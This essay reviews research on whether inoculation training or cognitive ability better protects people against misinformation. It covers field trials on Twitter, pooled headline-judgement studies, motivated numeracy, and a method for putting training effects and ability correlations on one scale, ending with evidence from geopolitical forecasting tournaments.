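Both field studies asked people about manipulation, which tells them what to look for. People scrolling through an ordinary feed get no such prompt, so they have to notice a technique on their own and then turn away from the post. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* examines whether training helps them do this. As its title indicates, the training did not help much. Emotional appeals are very common on social media and hold attention well, so a person who can identify one in a quiz may still read on without thinking about it.

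Sharing behaviour is a still more demanding test. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, with a target list of 967,640 accounts. The list was drawn from followers of accounts that had posted at least one tweet classified as misinformation. One group was meant to see the 30-second video on emotional language, and the other a video about how children learn. The researchers then looked at what each group posted and retweeted.

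Neither study found a benefit. In the first, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. In the second, the trained group did not post or retweet less anger, fear or sadness, and the few significant differences went in the wrong direction.

However, the campaigns were a poor test. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the people on an uploaded list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. Only about a quarter of the target audience then saw a video, so at most 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had received any training, and nobody knew which ones. If the video had made its viewers share a tenth fewer links to unreliable sites, the figure for the whole group would have fallen from 0.470% to about 0.466%, a change too small to notice. A follow-up survey on recognising manipulation got only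 68 valid responses, too few to support a conclusion.

The data were so noisy that the results depended on the time window. When Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the groups over the whole period, they found significant differences in most emotions. Over shorter periods, some of these differences disappeared or changed direction, and almost none remained in the hour around the start of the campaign. Other field studies have chosen their time windows without announcing them in advance, so a positive result over a few hours deserves some caution.

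Even a well-run campaign might do little to reduce the misinformation people share. The training can stop someone from sharing a misleading post only if they would otherwise have shared it by mistake, have paid attention to the video and see the post before they forget the lesson. Most people who share misinformation seem to do so from habit or for political reasons, and a lesson on emotional language gives them no reason to stop. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore suggest that the training may protect people from misinformation they see more than it reduces what they share.

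One intervention, a quiz about spotting troll accounts that Lees and others tested, had a substantial effect on behaviour. People who took it retweeted less for the following week. But they retweeted less of everything, possibly because the quiz had made them less sure what to trust online.

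## How much does cognitive ability protect people, and where does it fail?

Training wears off within days or weeks unless people practise, but cognitive ability is fairly stable in adults, so whatever protection it gives should last without practice. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is the largest analysis of that protection. It pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. People were right 68% of the time and did about equally well on true and false headlines.

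The CRT, the short test of whether people check a tempting wrong answer, measured cognitive ability. CRT scores had the strongest link with discrimination of any trait in the main analysis, with a coefficient of 0.66 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81), compared with 0.42 for being a Democrat rather than a Republican and 0.38 for age. Average discrimination (d′) was 1.19.

### How large is the advantage?

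The 0.66 is the difference in d′ between someone one standard deviation above the average CRT score and someone one standard deviation below it, not the effect of a single standard deviation. Sultan and colleagues divided the scores by two standard deviations, a convention that makes a continuous score comparable with a two-way split such as political party.

Under the model, the higher scorer would reject 81% of false headlines and accept 74% of true ones, while the lower scorer would reject 64% and accept 69%. (The model describes a typical person judging a typical headline, so these percentages are slightly above the accuracy in the raw data.) High scorers also had a shift of 0.19 towards calling headlines false. But they distinguished true headlines from false ones so much better that they would still accept more of the true ones, which greater suspicion alone could not explain.

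Eight of the 31 experiments did not measure CRT scores, so Sultan and colleagues assigned the average score to everyone in those eight. Filling gaps this way makes scores look less spread out than they are. If they scaled the scores after doing this, the "two standard deviations" would really be about 1.7, and 0.66 would slightly understate the advantage.

A more serious problem is that some of the link may reflect effort during the survey. In a separate analysis, participants recruited through the platform MTurk discriminated better than those from Lucid by 0.60, nearly as large as the CRT gap. Sultan and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that some participants click through quickly. Someone who does that will do badly on both the CRT and the headlines, whatever their ability.

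The choice of headlines matters too. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of earlier research, notes that most of these experiments took their false headlines from fact-checking websites and that many were blatantly untrue. Stopping to think is especially useful when a claim is absurd and the reader knows enough to see it. It should help less with a plausible claim on an unfamiliar subject, where the reader may not know anything relevant.

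### Why education adds so little

Education had no credible effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (0.07, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13). More educated people were slightly more likely to call headlines true (0.10), which made them more accurate on true headlines and less accurate on false ones.

The 0.07 is the estimate for education among people with the same CRT score, age and party. Graduates may still be better at judging news than other people overall. If universities attract or produce people who think more carefully, that benefit appears in the estimate for CRT scores.

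*Detecting fake news on Facebook* found, in a simple comparison of 87 people, that university-educated participants were far better at detecting fake news. The reported test result implies a gap of at least 1.3 standard deviations. A gap that large is hard to believe as a general rule, and the comparison did not control for anything that goes with education. The pooled analysis is the better guide, though it addresses a narrower question.

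Specific knowledge may be more useful than years of schooling. In a study described in the review of earlier research, people who scored one standard deviation lower on knowledge of how news organisations work rated fabricated headlines as 0.19 standard deviations more accurate.

### A large study that ranks reasoning last

Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,622 Americans and reached a different conclusion in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*. Participants judged ten real headlines and ten false ones that the language model GPT-2 had written. The table gives each trait's correlation with discernment. The last column gives the estimated correlation if the tests measured each trait without random error.

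| | Correlation | Corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | .43 | .54 |
| Political conservatism | −.34 | −.37 |
| Numeracy | .25 | .42 |
| CRT | .15 | .22 |

Roozenbeek and colleagues concluded that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better than analytical thinking does, but their data support a weaker claim. Many participants got nearly everything right on the numeracy test, so it could barely distinguish between them. The corrected correlation for numeracy is higher than the one for politics. The CRT had only three items and was not very reliable either. When participants simply answered "real" or "fake", none of the four correlations differed significantly from the others. Sultan and colleagues converted all their data to that format, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree.

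The larger problem is that myside bias was measured with a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. Hubeny and colleagues gave people a similar questionnaire and also measured myside bias directly, from how they judged claims that agreed or conflicted with their views. Open-minded thinkers showed slightly more myside bias about politics (.13) and slightly less about vaccines (−.12). The link for politics disappeared after the researchers controlled for party, and the link for vaccines was not significant to begin with.

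So a high score on the questionnaire is a poor sign that someone is free of myside bias. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that people who endorse open-minded standards are better at judging headlines, which is evidence that careful thinking is valuable.

The result for conservatism shows that conservatives were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, not that they favoured their own side more, so it isn't evidence of myside bias either. Sultan and colleagues also found that Republicans were worse at this, but found no credible difference between the parties in how much they favoured headlines that suited their side.

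### Fifteen traits and one common factor

Hubeny and colleagues looked more widely, relating 15 traits to discrimination, to the general threshold for accepting claims and to myside bias. They did this once with political headlines and once with 222 people who judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Four traits predicted discrimination both times:

| | Politics | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | .30 | .32 |
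| Actively open-minded thinking | .28 | .37 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.14 | −.48 |
| Receptivity to pseudo-profound nonsense | −.25 | −.22 |

The last trait is the tendency to find depth in randomly generated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". A further analysis suggested that the four traits predict discrimination mostly through something they share, which Hubeny and colleagues call reflective open-mindedness. Self-esteem, intellectual humility and the Big Five personality traits had no reliable link with discrimination.

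A correlation of .30 is respectable in this field but too weak to predict much about any one person. If scores on both tests follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher CRT score would judge headlines better about 60% of the time.

High scorers also had less of an advantage in avoiding false claims than in telling true claims from false ones. The correlation between CRT scores and accepting false political headlines was only −.19. Acceptance also depends on how readily people accept headlines in general, and CRT scores were unrelated to that in both studies. But Sultan and colleagues found that high scorers were more cautious in a much larger sample, so a small link probably exists.

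### What studies with intelligence tests found

These studies all used the CRT or numeracy questions rather than an intelligence test. Studies that did use intelligence tests have mostly been about other kinds of error.

Misleading information can give people false memories. In a typical experiment, people watch a slideshow of a crime, then read an account that gets some details wrong, such as giving the thief a screwdriver when the slides showed a spanner. When later asked what they saw, some remember the screwdriver. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, reviewed nine such studies, which reported 23 links between a cognitive ability and susceptibility. Almost all the links suggested that more able people were less susceptible, at least under some conditions.

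The evidence is less broad than it seems, because 11 of the 23 results come from one study in China. Zhu and others tested 436 people there, with an average age of about 20. Accepting false details correlated at −.35 with scores on Raven's matrices (a test of abstract reasoning with patterns), −.29 with the non-verbal part of the Wechsler intelligence scale, and −.13 with the verbal part.

Other results for verbal ability were mixed. A vocabulary test predicted resistance in a study with 219 people but not in a later one with 1,165. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) made no difference in one experiment. In another, high scorers were more accurate about the details that a later account had misreported, but they were also more accurate about other details, so they may just have remembered the event better. Brassil and colleagues point out that none of the studies with non-verbal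 tests reported the figures needed to check for this.

An eyewitness also has no argument to weigh, because the false detail comes without any justification. Resisting it may therefore depend mostly on having noticed and remembered the original. But a good memory doesn't guarantee protection, since even people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail pick up false details.

Research on corrections is closer to the problem of judging arguments. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) chose a subject on which few people have strong views. Participants read about an invented Estonian company that let its employees set their own working hours. Some read a version saying that the scheme had lost money because people worked late and inefficiently. Everyone then did ten logic problems of the form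 "if P or Q, then R". Afterwards, the participants who had read about the losses read a fact-check attributing them to expired supply contracts.

The fact-check improved attitudes to flexible hours more among people who did better on the logic problems. The standardised effects were 0.15 in the first experiment, with 355 people, and 0.17 in the second, with 725. How much reasoning mattered differed significantly between misinformed readers and the control group in the second experiment, but the difference fell just short of significance in the first (p = .064).

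This finding is somewhat ambiguous because the study measured how far attitudes moved after the correction. People could move further because they understood the correction better or because the false report had affected them more in the first place. When Hutmacher and colleagues looked only at final attitudes, they found no evidence that better reasoners were less affected by the misinformation after the correction.

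An older experiment by De keersmaecker and Roets does show a difference in final attitudes. People read that a young woman had stolen drugs, then learned that she hadn't. After the correction, people with high scores on a Wechsler vocabulary test no longer thought less of her because of the story, but low scorers still did. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the test measured acquired verbal knowledge more than reasoning.

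Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mental effort, is different from cognitive ability. Hutmacher and colleagues found that it had no effect on how far people accepted a correction. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, a national survey, found that people with a higher need for cognition were better at identifying false news.

The results from intelligence tests are therefore mostly in the same direction as the CRT results, and the clearer links are of roughly similar size. But none of these studies included the most relevant experiment, which would give people a full intelligence test and then ask them to judge a mixture of true and false claims.

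### Do able people reason their way to their own side?

The topics in the last few studies gave people little reason to prefer one answer. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) examines what happens when people do have a preference. It compares two explanations of why the public disagrees about evidence on subjects such as gun control. If people disagree because they cannot interpret the evidence, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. If people use their reasoning to defend their group's position, those who are good with numbers should disagree more, because they should be better at defending it.

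Participants had to work out from a table of results whether a skin cream for a rash had worked or, in another version, whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had worked. Suppose that 200 patients who used a cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of the cream's users improved, compared with 80% of the others. But someone who focused on the largest number, the 200 who improved with the cream, could wrongly conclude that it worked.

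More numerate people did substantially better when the question was about a skin cream. When it was about a gun ban, answers were less accurate overall and divided along political lines, and the most numerate people were more divided than the rest.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, looking at the table again and finding the mistake when they dislike the tempting answer, but stopping there when they like it. If so, skill makes people more partisan but also more accurate. A person who checks only unwelcome answers will solve the problems in which the tempting answer is unwelcome, and will get the rest wrong about as often as someone who never checks. Skill would reduce accuracy overall only if numerate people argued themselves out of correct answers that others accept.

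Later researchers have mostly failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, participants favoured conclusions that suited their politics, but more numerate participants were no more likely to do so. The philosophical critique *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other failed attempts to find the effect, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and a modified version that Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran with 746 Western Europeans, using immigration policy instead of guns.

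Some evidence does support the effect. A replication with a large online sample found results similar to the original, and in 2017 Kahan and Peters replied to early claims that the effect did not replicate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took the concerns about earlier replications into account, used a large sample chosen to represent the US population, and found no association. Given that result and the other failed replications, the effect is probably either small or limited to certain topics and tasks.

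### Reflection improves accuracy and leaves partisanship alone

Pennycook and Rand have defended the rival account, that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think, and that thinking helps them whichever side the news favours. Gawronski, Ng and Luke argue in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* that both accounts can be partly right, because being poor at telling true claims from false ones and partisan bias are separate causes of accepting false claims.

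Four experiments with 2,423 people varied how much people reflected while reading, and found that more reflection made them better at telling true information from false. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with CRT scores, though it concerns the act of reflecting and not the ability. Partisan bias was unrelated to this skill and was stronger in people who were more confident. It also predicted who would fall for misinformation better than the skill did. On political subjects, then, reflection seems to help with the less important of the two causes of falling for misinformation.

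Hubeny and colleagues also found no significant correlation between CRT scores and myside bias, either for politics (.11) or for vaccines (−.12). They had expected ten of their 15 traits to predict myside bias, but none did so reliably. A 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak similarly found that intelligence itself had very little relation to myside bias. The evidence from headlines is narrower because it concerns only the CRT.

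Sultan and colleagues found in their pooled data that people were more willing to accept headlines that fit their views than headlines that didn't (0.29), and that this tendency was slightly stronger among people with high CRT scores (0.16, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24). They call the second effect motivated reflection and advise caution because it is small. They point out that its size could explain why small studies missed it, but not why large ones did.

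The name also implies an explanation that the data can't confirm. Congenial headlines may be more familiar, and people were much more likely to believe headlines they recognised. People may also judge new claims against what they already believe, and more reflective people may hold firmer political beliefs. That would produce the same pattern even if people had no wish to protect their side.

The model's coefficients show whether the extra partisanship outweighs the better discrimination. The table compares people one standard deviation above and below the average on the CRT. "Congenial" and "uncongenial" headlines are also one standard deviation from the average.

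| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT, congenial | 80% | 23% |
| Higher CRT, uncongenial | 66% | 15% |
| Lower CRT, congenial | 73% | 39% |
| Lower CRT, uncongenial | 64% | 33% |

The people who scored higher on cognitive ability are more partisan. Their threshold for accepting a headline differs by 0.37 between headlines that favour their side and headlines that favour the other side, compared with 0.21 for the lower scorers. But they are more accurate on all four kinds of headline, true or false and favouring either side. For example, they accept 23% of the false headlines that favour their side, while the lower scorers accept 39%.

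Higher scorers have almost no advantage in accepting uncomfortable truths, accepting 66% compared with 64% for lower scorers. For true headlines two standard deviations on the uncongenial side, the same calculation puts higher scorers slightly behind, at 58% compared with 60%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but accepting true claims they strongly dislike is the one task in these data where ability might make people worse. Even with such headlines, higher scorers would be more accurate over an equal mix of true and false ones, because they would reject many more of the false ones.

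The evidence therefore gives no good reason to think cognitive ability makes people worse judges overall, even on political subjects, but ability does very little to make them fairer to the other side. A clever partisan will catch more false claims than a less clever one, but may be no more willing to accept a sound argument from an opponent.

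## Which protects more when both are put on one scale?

Researchers describe the benefits of training and of ability in different statistics. Studies of training usually give the gap between trained and untrained people in standard deviations (d), while studies of ability usually give a correlation (r). A short calculation puts the two on one scale. If ability has a correlation of r with some outcome, people who are one standard deviation higher in ability score r standard deviations higher on that outcome, on average. Training that adds d standard deviations therefore matches an ability gap of x, where

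x × r = d, so x = d ÷ r

Suppose that training improves people's judgement by 0.20 standard deviations and that ability has a correlation of 0.25 with judgement. The training is then equivalent to a difference in ability of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8 standard deviations. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if the correlation is with IQ, the training is equivalent to 12 points. Trained people with an IQ of 100 should judge about as well as untrained people with an IQ of 112.

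A gap of 0.8 standard deviations is the difference in average ability between a whole pool of applicants and the half who score better on a hiring test. In this example, hiring that half would improve judgement as much as the training course would.

### The calculation with published figures

For judging truth, a reasonable value of r is .30, the correlation Hubeny and colleagues found between CRT scores and the ability to tell true political headlines from false ones. For statements about vaccines, they found .32. For recognising manipulation techniques, r is less certain. Roozenbeek and colleagues gave the CRT to the viewers of their five videos, but they reported whether CRT scores changed the videos' effect, not how closely the scores were related to recognition. The recognition rows in the table therefore use the .30 from judging political headlines.

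| Outcome | Training | Time of test | d | Matching gap in CRT scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a technique | Five videos, average | Straight after | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Recognising a technique | Six later videos, average | Straight after | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Recognising a technique | One video, no immediate test | 2 days | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Recognising a technique | One video and an immediate test | 29 days | 0.23 | 0.8 |
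| Recognising a technique | The same, with a memory booster | 29 days | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Judging truth | Inoculation, typical estimate | Straight after | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Judging truth | Letter of advice to a relative | 4 weeks | 0.21 | 0.7 |

Training does best when recognition is tested straight after the five videos. The average viewer then recognises a technique about as well as an untrained person who outscores 95% of people on the CRT. But the six videos by Biddlestone and colleagues had less than a third of the effect, so the result depends heavily on which videos are used. It also depends on the correlation, which is borrowed from research on judging headlines. Ability may well be more closely related to recognition, because spotting a false dichotomy resembles answering a reasoning-test question. If r were .50, the five videos would match a gap of 1.0 standard deviations in CRT score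 instead of 1.7.

At the typical estimate of 0.20, the average trained person judges truth as well as an untrained person who outscores about 75% of people on the CRT. That would be a respectable gain from a short course, but 0.20 may be too high for ordinary news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing *Bad News* had little if any effect on how well people told true news from false.

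The two effects can be compared directly in d′, without converting them into standard deviations of the outcome. In the pooled American data of Sultan and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT had a d′ about 0.33 higher. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, the critical preprint, estimated that inoculation raised d′ by 0.002, with an upper limit of 0.144. Even that upper limit would match a CRT gap of only 0.44 standard deviations. Paying people for correct answers, the only treatment that clearly worked in that analysis, raised d′ by 0.60.

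How well the video protects people after a month depends on practice. In the experiments by Maertens and his co-authors, people who judged examples straight after the video still had an advantage equal to that of scoring 0.8 standard deviations higher on the CRT, or 1.5 with a memory booster. Without this immediate test, the effect of a similar video had vanished within two days, so almost any advantage in ability would protect people more.

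The last row of the table comes from *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a follow-up to a Hungarian trial in which young people advised relatives on spotting false news. After four weeks, belief in false political news was lower in the trained group (d = 0.27) and belief in true news was unchanged, as we would expect if judgement had really improved. But the evidence for the 0.21 is mixed. It was statistically significant (p = .014), but the reported Bayes factor favoured no effect by about four to one. The effect was clearer for pro-government news (0.23) than for pro-opposition news (0.10, not significant).

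### Trials that measured both in the same people

The table takes d and r from different groups of people, but a few trials provide both for the same group. *A prosocial fake news intervention with durable effects* (Orosz, Paskuj and colleagues, 2023) describes the original Hungarian trial, in which 801 university students received the training or control materials. The trained students read six tips, such as checking the source of a story and being wary of stories that stoke fear, then wrote a letter explaining the tips to a family member who was less comfortable online. The idea was that people persuade themselves when they advise someone they care about. The control group wrote about embarrassing habits on social media, such as misusing emojis.

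Trained students rated false headlines as less accurate than the control group did, by 0.32 standard deviations right after the training and 0.22 four weeks later. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT rated the headlines 0.15 standard deviations lower. The effect of training was therefore equivalent to a CRT difference of 2.1 standard deviations at first and, if the link between CRT scores and ratings stayed the same, about 1.5 after four weeks.

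*Digital Resilience Through Training Protocols* allows a similar calculation with education in place of ability. Trained participants scored 0.84 on detecting fake news and the control group scored 0.78, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations (d). Education had a correlation of .153 with the score, so the difference between the groups was as large as that associated with about 2.3 standard deviations of education.

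Both figures are about three times the 0.7 in the table. Their advantage is that the same people judged the same headlines, but there are good reasons to expect lower figures elsewhere. University students vary less in ability than the public does, so a standard deviation among them is a smaller difference. If their CRT scores were only 70% as spread out as the public's, the gap of 2.1 would shrink to about 1.5 on the public's scale. Education is also a poor stand-in for ability, since it added almost nothing to CRT scores in the pooled data. And Orosz and colleagues measured belief in false headlines, controlling for ratings of true ones, which is not quite the same as measuring discrimination.

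The Hungarian exercise also took more effort than watching a video. Students spent about ten minutes on the letter, and Orosz and colleagues doubt that the effect would last without that effort. The training did not change what students were willing to share.

### Mixing outcomes and samples

The calculation assumes that d and r refer to the same outcome. Training looks far better when only belief in false claims is measured. Lu and colleagues found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations. In the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues, CRT scores had correlations of −.19 and −.27 with accepting false claims. Dividing 0.36 by the size of each correlation gives equivalent gaps in CRT scores of 1.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for judging truth. Part of the difference is probably because training makes people more suspicious, which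 has little to do with CRT scores.

A standard deviation of the outcome can also be a different amount in different tests. In the data of Hubeny and colleagues, d′ had a standard deviation of 0.49 for political headlines and 0.69 for vaccine statements. Imagine a course that raises d′ by 0.10 on both:

| | Politics | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in standard deviations (d) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with CRT scores (r) | .30 | .32 |
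| Matching gap in CRT scores (SD) | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The course works equally well on the political and vaccine tests, but its effect equals that of a larger difference in ability on the political test, because ability matters less there. Combining d from the political test with r from the vaccine test would give 0.64, which overstates the value of the course for vaccines by about 40%.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 274 participants, the 95% interval around a correlation of .30 runs from about .19 to .40. If d is exactly 0.20, the gap in CRT scores that matches the effect of training is about 0.7 standard deviations, but it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. Training may therefore be worth clearly less than one standard deviation of CRT scores, or about the same.

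### If the correlation is not a cause

The formula treats a correlation as if raising someone's ability by one standard deviation would improve their judgement by r. But some of the correlation may come from other things, such as the reflective open-mindedness that CRT scores partly measure. In the data of Hubeny and colleagues, CRT scores had some connection with discrimination beyond this shared factor, but that connection did not replicate across the two studies. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reports that belief in pseudoscience was the most important factor in discrimination. That belief could cause poor judgement, result from it, or do both.

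A training effect of 0.20 matches an increase in ability of 0.7 standard deviations if the whole correlation of .30 is causal. If only half of it were causal, the matching increase would be 1.3 standard deviations. If none of it were, no increase in ability would match the training.

An employer choosing staff can worry less about this. A person with a high CRT score is a better choice even if the reason is open-mindedness, because the employer gets both traits by hiring that person. But the correlation has to hold among the people who apply. If it arises partly because some survey participants click through both tests without reading, it will be weaker among applicants, who all want the job and are trying to do well.

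In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) give an example of how a correlation can mislead. They gave 116 German students a half-hour text, either on five kinds of bad argument or on fake news. About a week later, the students who had studied bad arguments were much better at spotting and explaining them (d = 1.07). Across all the students, this skill correlated at .37 with telling real news from fake. If the skill caused the better judgement and nothing else differed, the students who had studied arguments should have scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on the news test (1.07 × .37), but the two groups did equally well.

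One explanation is that the lesson on fake news helped just as much in a different way, by teaching seven signs of a fake story. Another is that careful students did well on both tests, which would create a correlation even if knowing about fallacies did not improve news judgement. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves some doubt about how long the lesson's effect lasts, because the second session began with four practice questions that refreshed the lesson just before the test.

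### From CRT scores to IQ points

Multiplying the last column of the first table by 15 gives about 10 for judging truth, but this is not a number of IQ points because the CRT is not an intelligence test. The size of the ability gap that matches a training effect also depends heavily on which ability is measured. In the survey of 2,622 Americans described earlier, judging headlines correlated .15 with CRT scores and .25 with numeracy. A training effect of 0.20 therefore matches a gap of 1.3 standard deviations in CRT scores but 0.8 in numeracy, even though the same people judged the same headlines. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* also found that numeracy was the most consistent predictor of resistance, so it deserves at least as much attention as the CRT.

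Correlations with actual intelligence tests come mainly from research on eyewitness memory. In the Chinese study of 436 people, accepting false details correlated −.35 with a test of abstract reasoning and −.13 with verbal intelligence. If judging claims had links of the same strength, a training effect of 0.20 would be worth about 9 IQ points by the first measure and 23 by the second. Because this range is so wide, and because remembering a slideshow is not the same as judging a claim, the evidence does not support quoting a single number of IQ points for prebunking.

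Random error in the tests also affects the comparison. Error in the headline test lowers d and r in the same proportion, so it cancels out if both come from the same test. Error in the ability test lowers only r, which makes training look better than it is. The CRT in the political study had a reliability of .77. Multiplying the matching gap by the square root of .77 corrects for this and lowers the gap from 0.67 to 0.58.

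### Gaps wider than the test

The formula also assumes that each additional standard deviation of ability brings the same benefit, whatever the starting level. This is probably harmless for small gaps, but it can produce impossible results for large ones. The seven-item CRT that Hubeny and colleagues used had an average score of 4.02 and a standard deviation of 2.03, so a perfect score is only 1.5 standard deviations above average. The first row of the table requires a score 1.7 standard deviations above average, which nobody can get on that test. The lesson's effect on bad arguments (1.07) would match a gap of 3.6 standard deviations, which is more than the difference between zero and seven correct answers.

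A longer test would allow higher scores, but researchers would still have to show that judgement keeps improving among the highest scorers. If the benefit of ability levelled off above the average, even the most able untrained people might not catch up with trained people. If the benefit grew faster at higher levels, a smaller difference in ability would be enough to match the effect of training. Large results from the formula are best read as meaning that training protects more than ability differences usually do, not as exact figures.

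Soon after a good lesson, training almost certainly helps people recognise a manipulation technique more than a realistic advantage in ability does. Ability helps modestly more with judging whether something is true, because a training effect of 0.20 is worth somewhat less than one standard deviation of CRT scores, and the true effect of training on ordinary news may be smaller. This gap widens if people do not practise what they have learned.

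### Do the two add up?

This comparison does not show whether people need both defences. The two defences would be substitutes, and one would be enough, if training helped less able people most and left the more able roughly where they were. But more able people might learn more from the same lesson. If neither is true, everyone gains about the same amount and the two benefits add up.

In Roozenbeek and colleagues' laboratory studies of the videos, neither CRT scores nor numeracy consistently changed how much people gained. Orosz and colleagues also found no significant difference in gains by CRT score, either straight after the training or four weeks later. CRT scores did not matter in Guo and colleagues' trial of the misinformation briefing either.

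These results rule out large differences but not small ones. Each video study had about 1,080 participants, which gives the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the training effect changes by at least about 0.16 per standard deviation of CRT scores. The average effect on recognition was 0.50. If it had been 0.50 for average scorers and 0.60 for people one standard deviation higher, a single study would probably have missed the difference. Pooling the five studies that included the CRT would give 5,416 participants, enough to detect a change of about 0.07. The existing trials provide little evidence on whether able people gain more at judging truth, where the whole training effect may be 0.20 or less.

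The preprint on discrimination and criterion reports that people with greater analytical thinking showed better discrimination after prebunking and were more ready to call things false. It seems more likely that they were already better judges before the training than that they gained more from it, because the preprint's overall estimate for inoculation was close to zero.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, by Tobia Spampatti and three co-authors (2023), reports a larger test, with 6,816 participants. Each trained participant read one of six short texts, then 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. After each tweet, participants rated how they felt about climate action. Three texts appealed mainly to thinking: one described the scientific consensus, one was open about the costs of climate action, and one asked people to consider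 whether information was accurate. The other three appealed to trust in scientists, moral duty or positive feelings.

The texts gave little protection against the tweets. The tweets made people feel less positive about climate action by 0.33 standard deviations, and no text clearly prevented this across all 20 tweets. The text on accuracy helped people tell true climate statements from false ones (0.17), a slightly larger effect than the harm the tweets had done to this ability (0.14). None of the texts made people more likely to call everything false.

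Spampatti and colleagues predicted that reflective people would benefit more from the texts that appealed to thinking, and intuitive people more from the others. Scores on a four-item version of the CRT made no overall difference to how well the two kinds of text protected people's feelings about climate action (P = 0.61). But a more complicated analysis of how ratings changed from tweet to tweet found some support for the prediction (P = 0.036). Reflective people's ratings fell less with each tweet after a text that appealed to thinking, and more after one that appealed to feelings or trust. The text on trust in scientists seemed to protect intuitive people best.

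If this pattern held up, it would mean that a course should suit the people who take it, but the evidence so far is weak. Four of the six texts showed some sign of working differently for reflective and intuitive people, with P values between 0.012 and 0.043, but none of these would pass a simple correction for testing six texts. The difference is also small. Taken at face value, the coefficient of 0.02 points per tweet for each CRT item adds up to about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale between the highest and lowest CRT scorers after 20 tweets, while the tweets themselves had lowered the ratings by about 8 points.

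The study also provides little evidence about lessons on manipulation techniques. Its texts warned people about misleading tactics without explaining how any of them worked, and this analysis measured a feeling rather than a judgement. Designing separate courses for reflective and intuitive people on this basis would be unwise.

The best working assumption is therefore that the two benefits add together. If training raises scores on judging truth by 0.20 standard deviations, and a CRT score one standard deviation above average is worth another 0.30, someone with both should score 0.50 standard deviations above the average untrained person. They would judge truth better than about 69% of untrained people, compared with 58% for someone with only the training and 62% for someone with only the higher CRT score.

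## What do other judgement tasks show about training and ability?

Few misinformation studies examine both training and ability in the same people, and those that do mostly measure ability with the CRT. Research on forecasting allows a better comparison. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, tested its volunteers' reasoning and then randomly assigned them to a short course or no course.

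### Forecasting world events

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Forecasters gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. The project scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply.

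The more successful of two courses took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, while others discussed the questions in online teams. In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into elite teams. The table shows average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. Lower scores are better.

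| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, with the course | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no course | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, with the course | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Elite teams | – | 0.19 |

The course improved these scores by about a tenth. The benefit was less consistent at other times. In the second year, for example, trained and untrained teams both scored 0.16 in the last week of a question. But some of the "untrained" forecasters that year had taken the project's other course the year before, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

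Forty-five minutes of teaching still made a difference months later, which is remarkable given that the effect of one inoculation video vanished within two days when people took no test straight after it. The forecasters had far more practice than the video's viewers. They could return to the course material at any time, and they saw new scores whenever a question closed. The tournament eventually ran for four years, and trained forecasters did better each year, by 6% to 12%.

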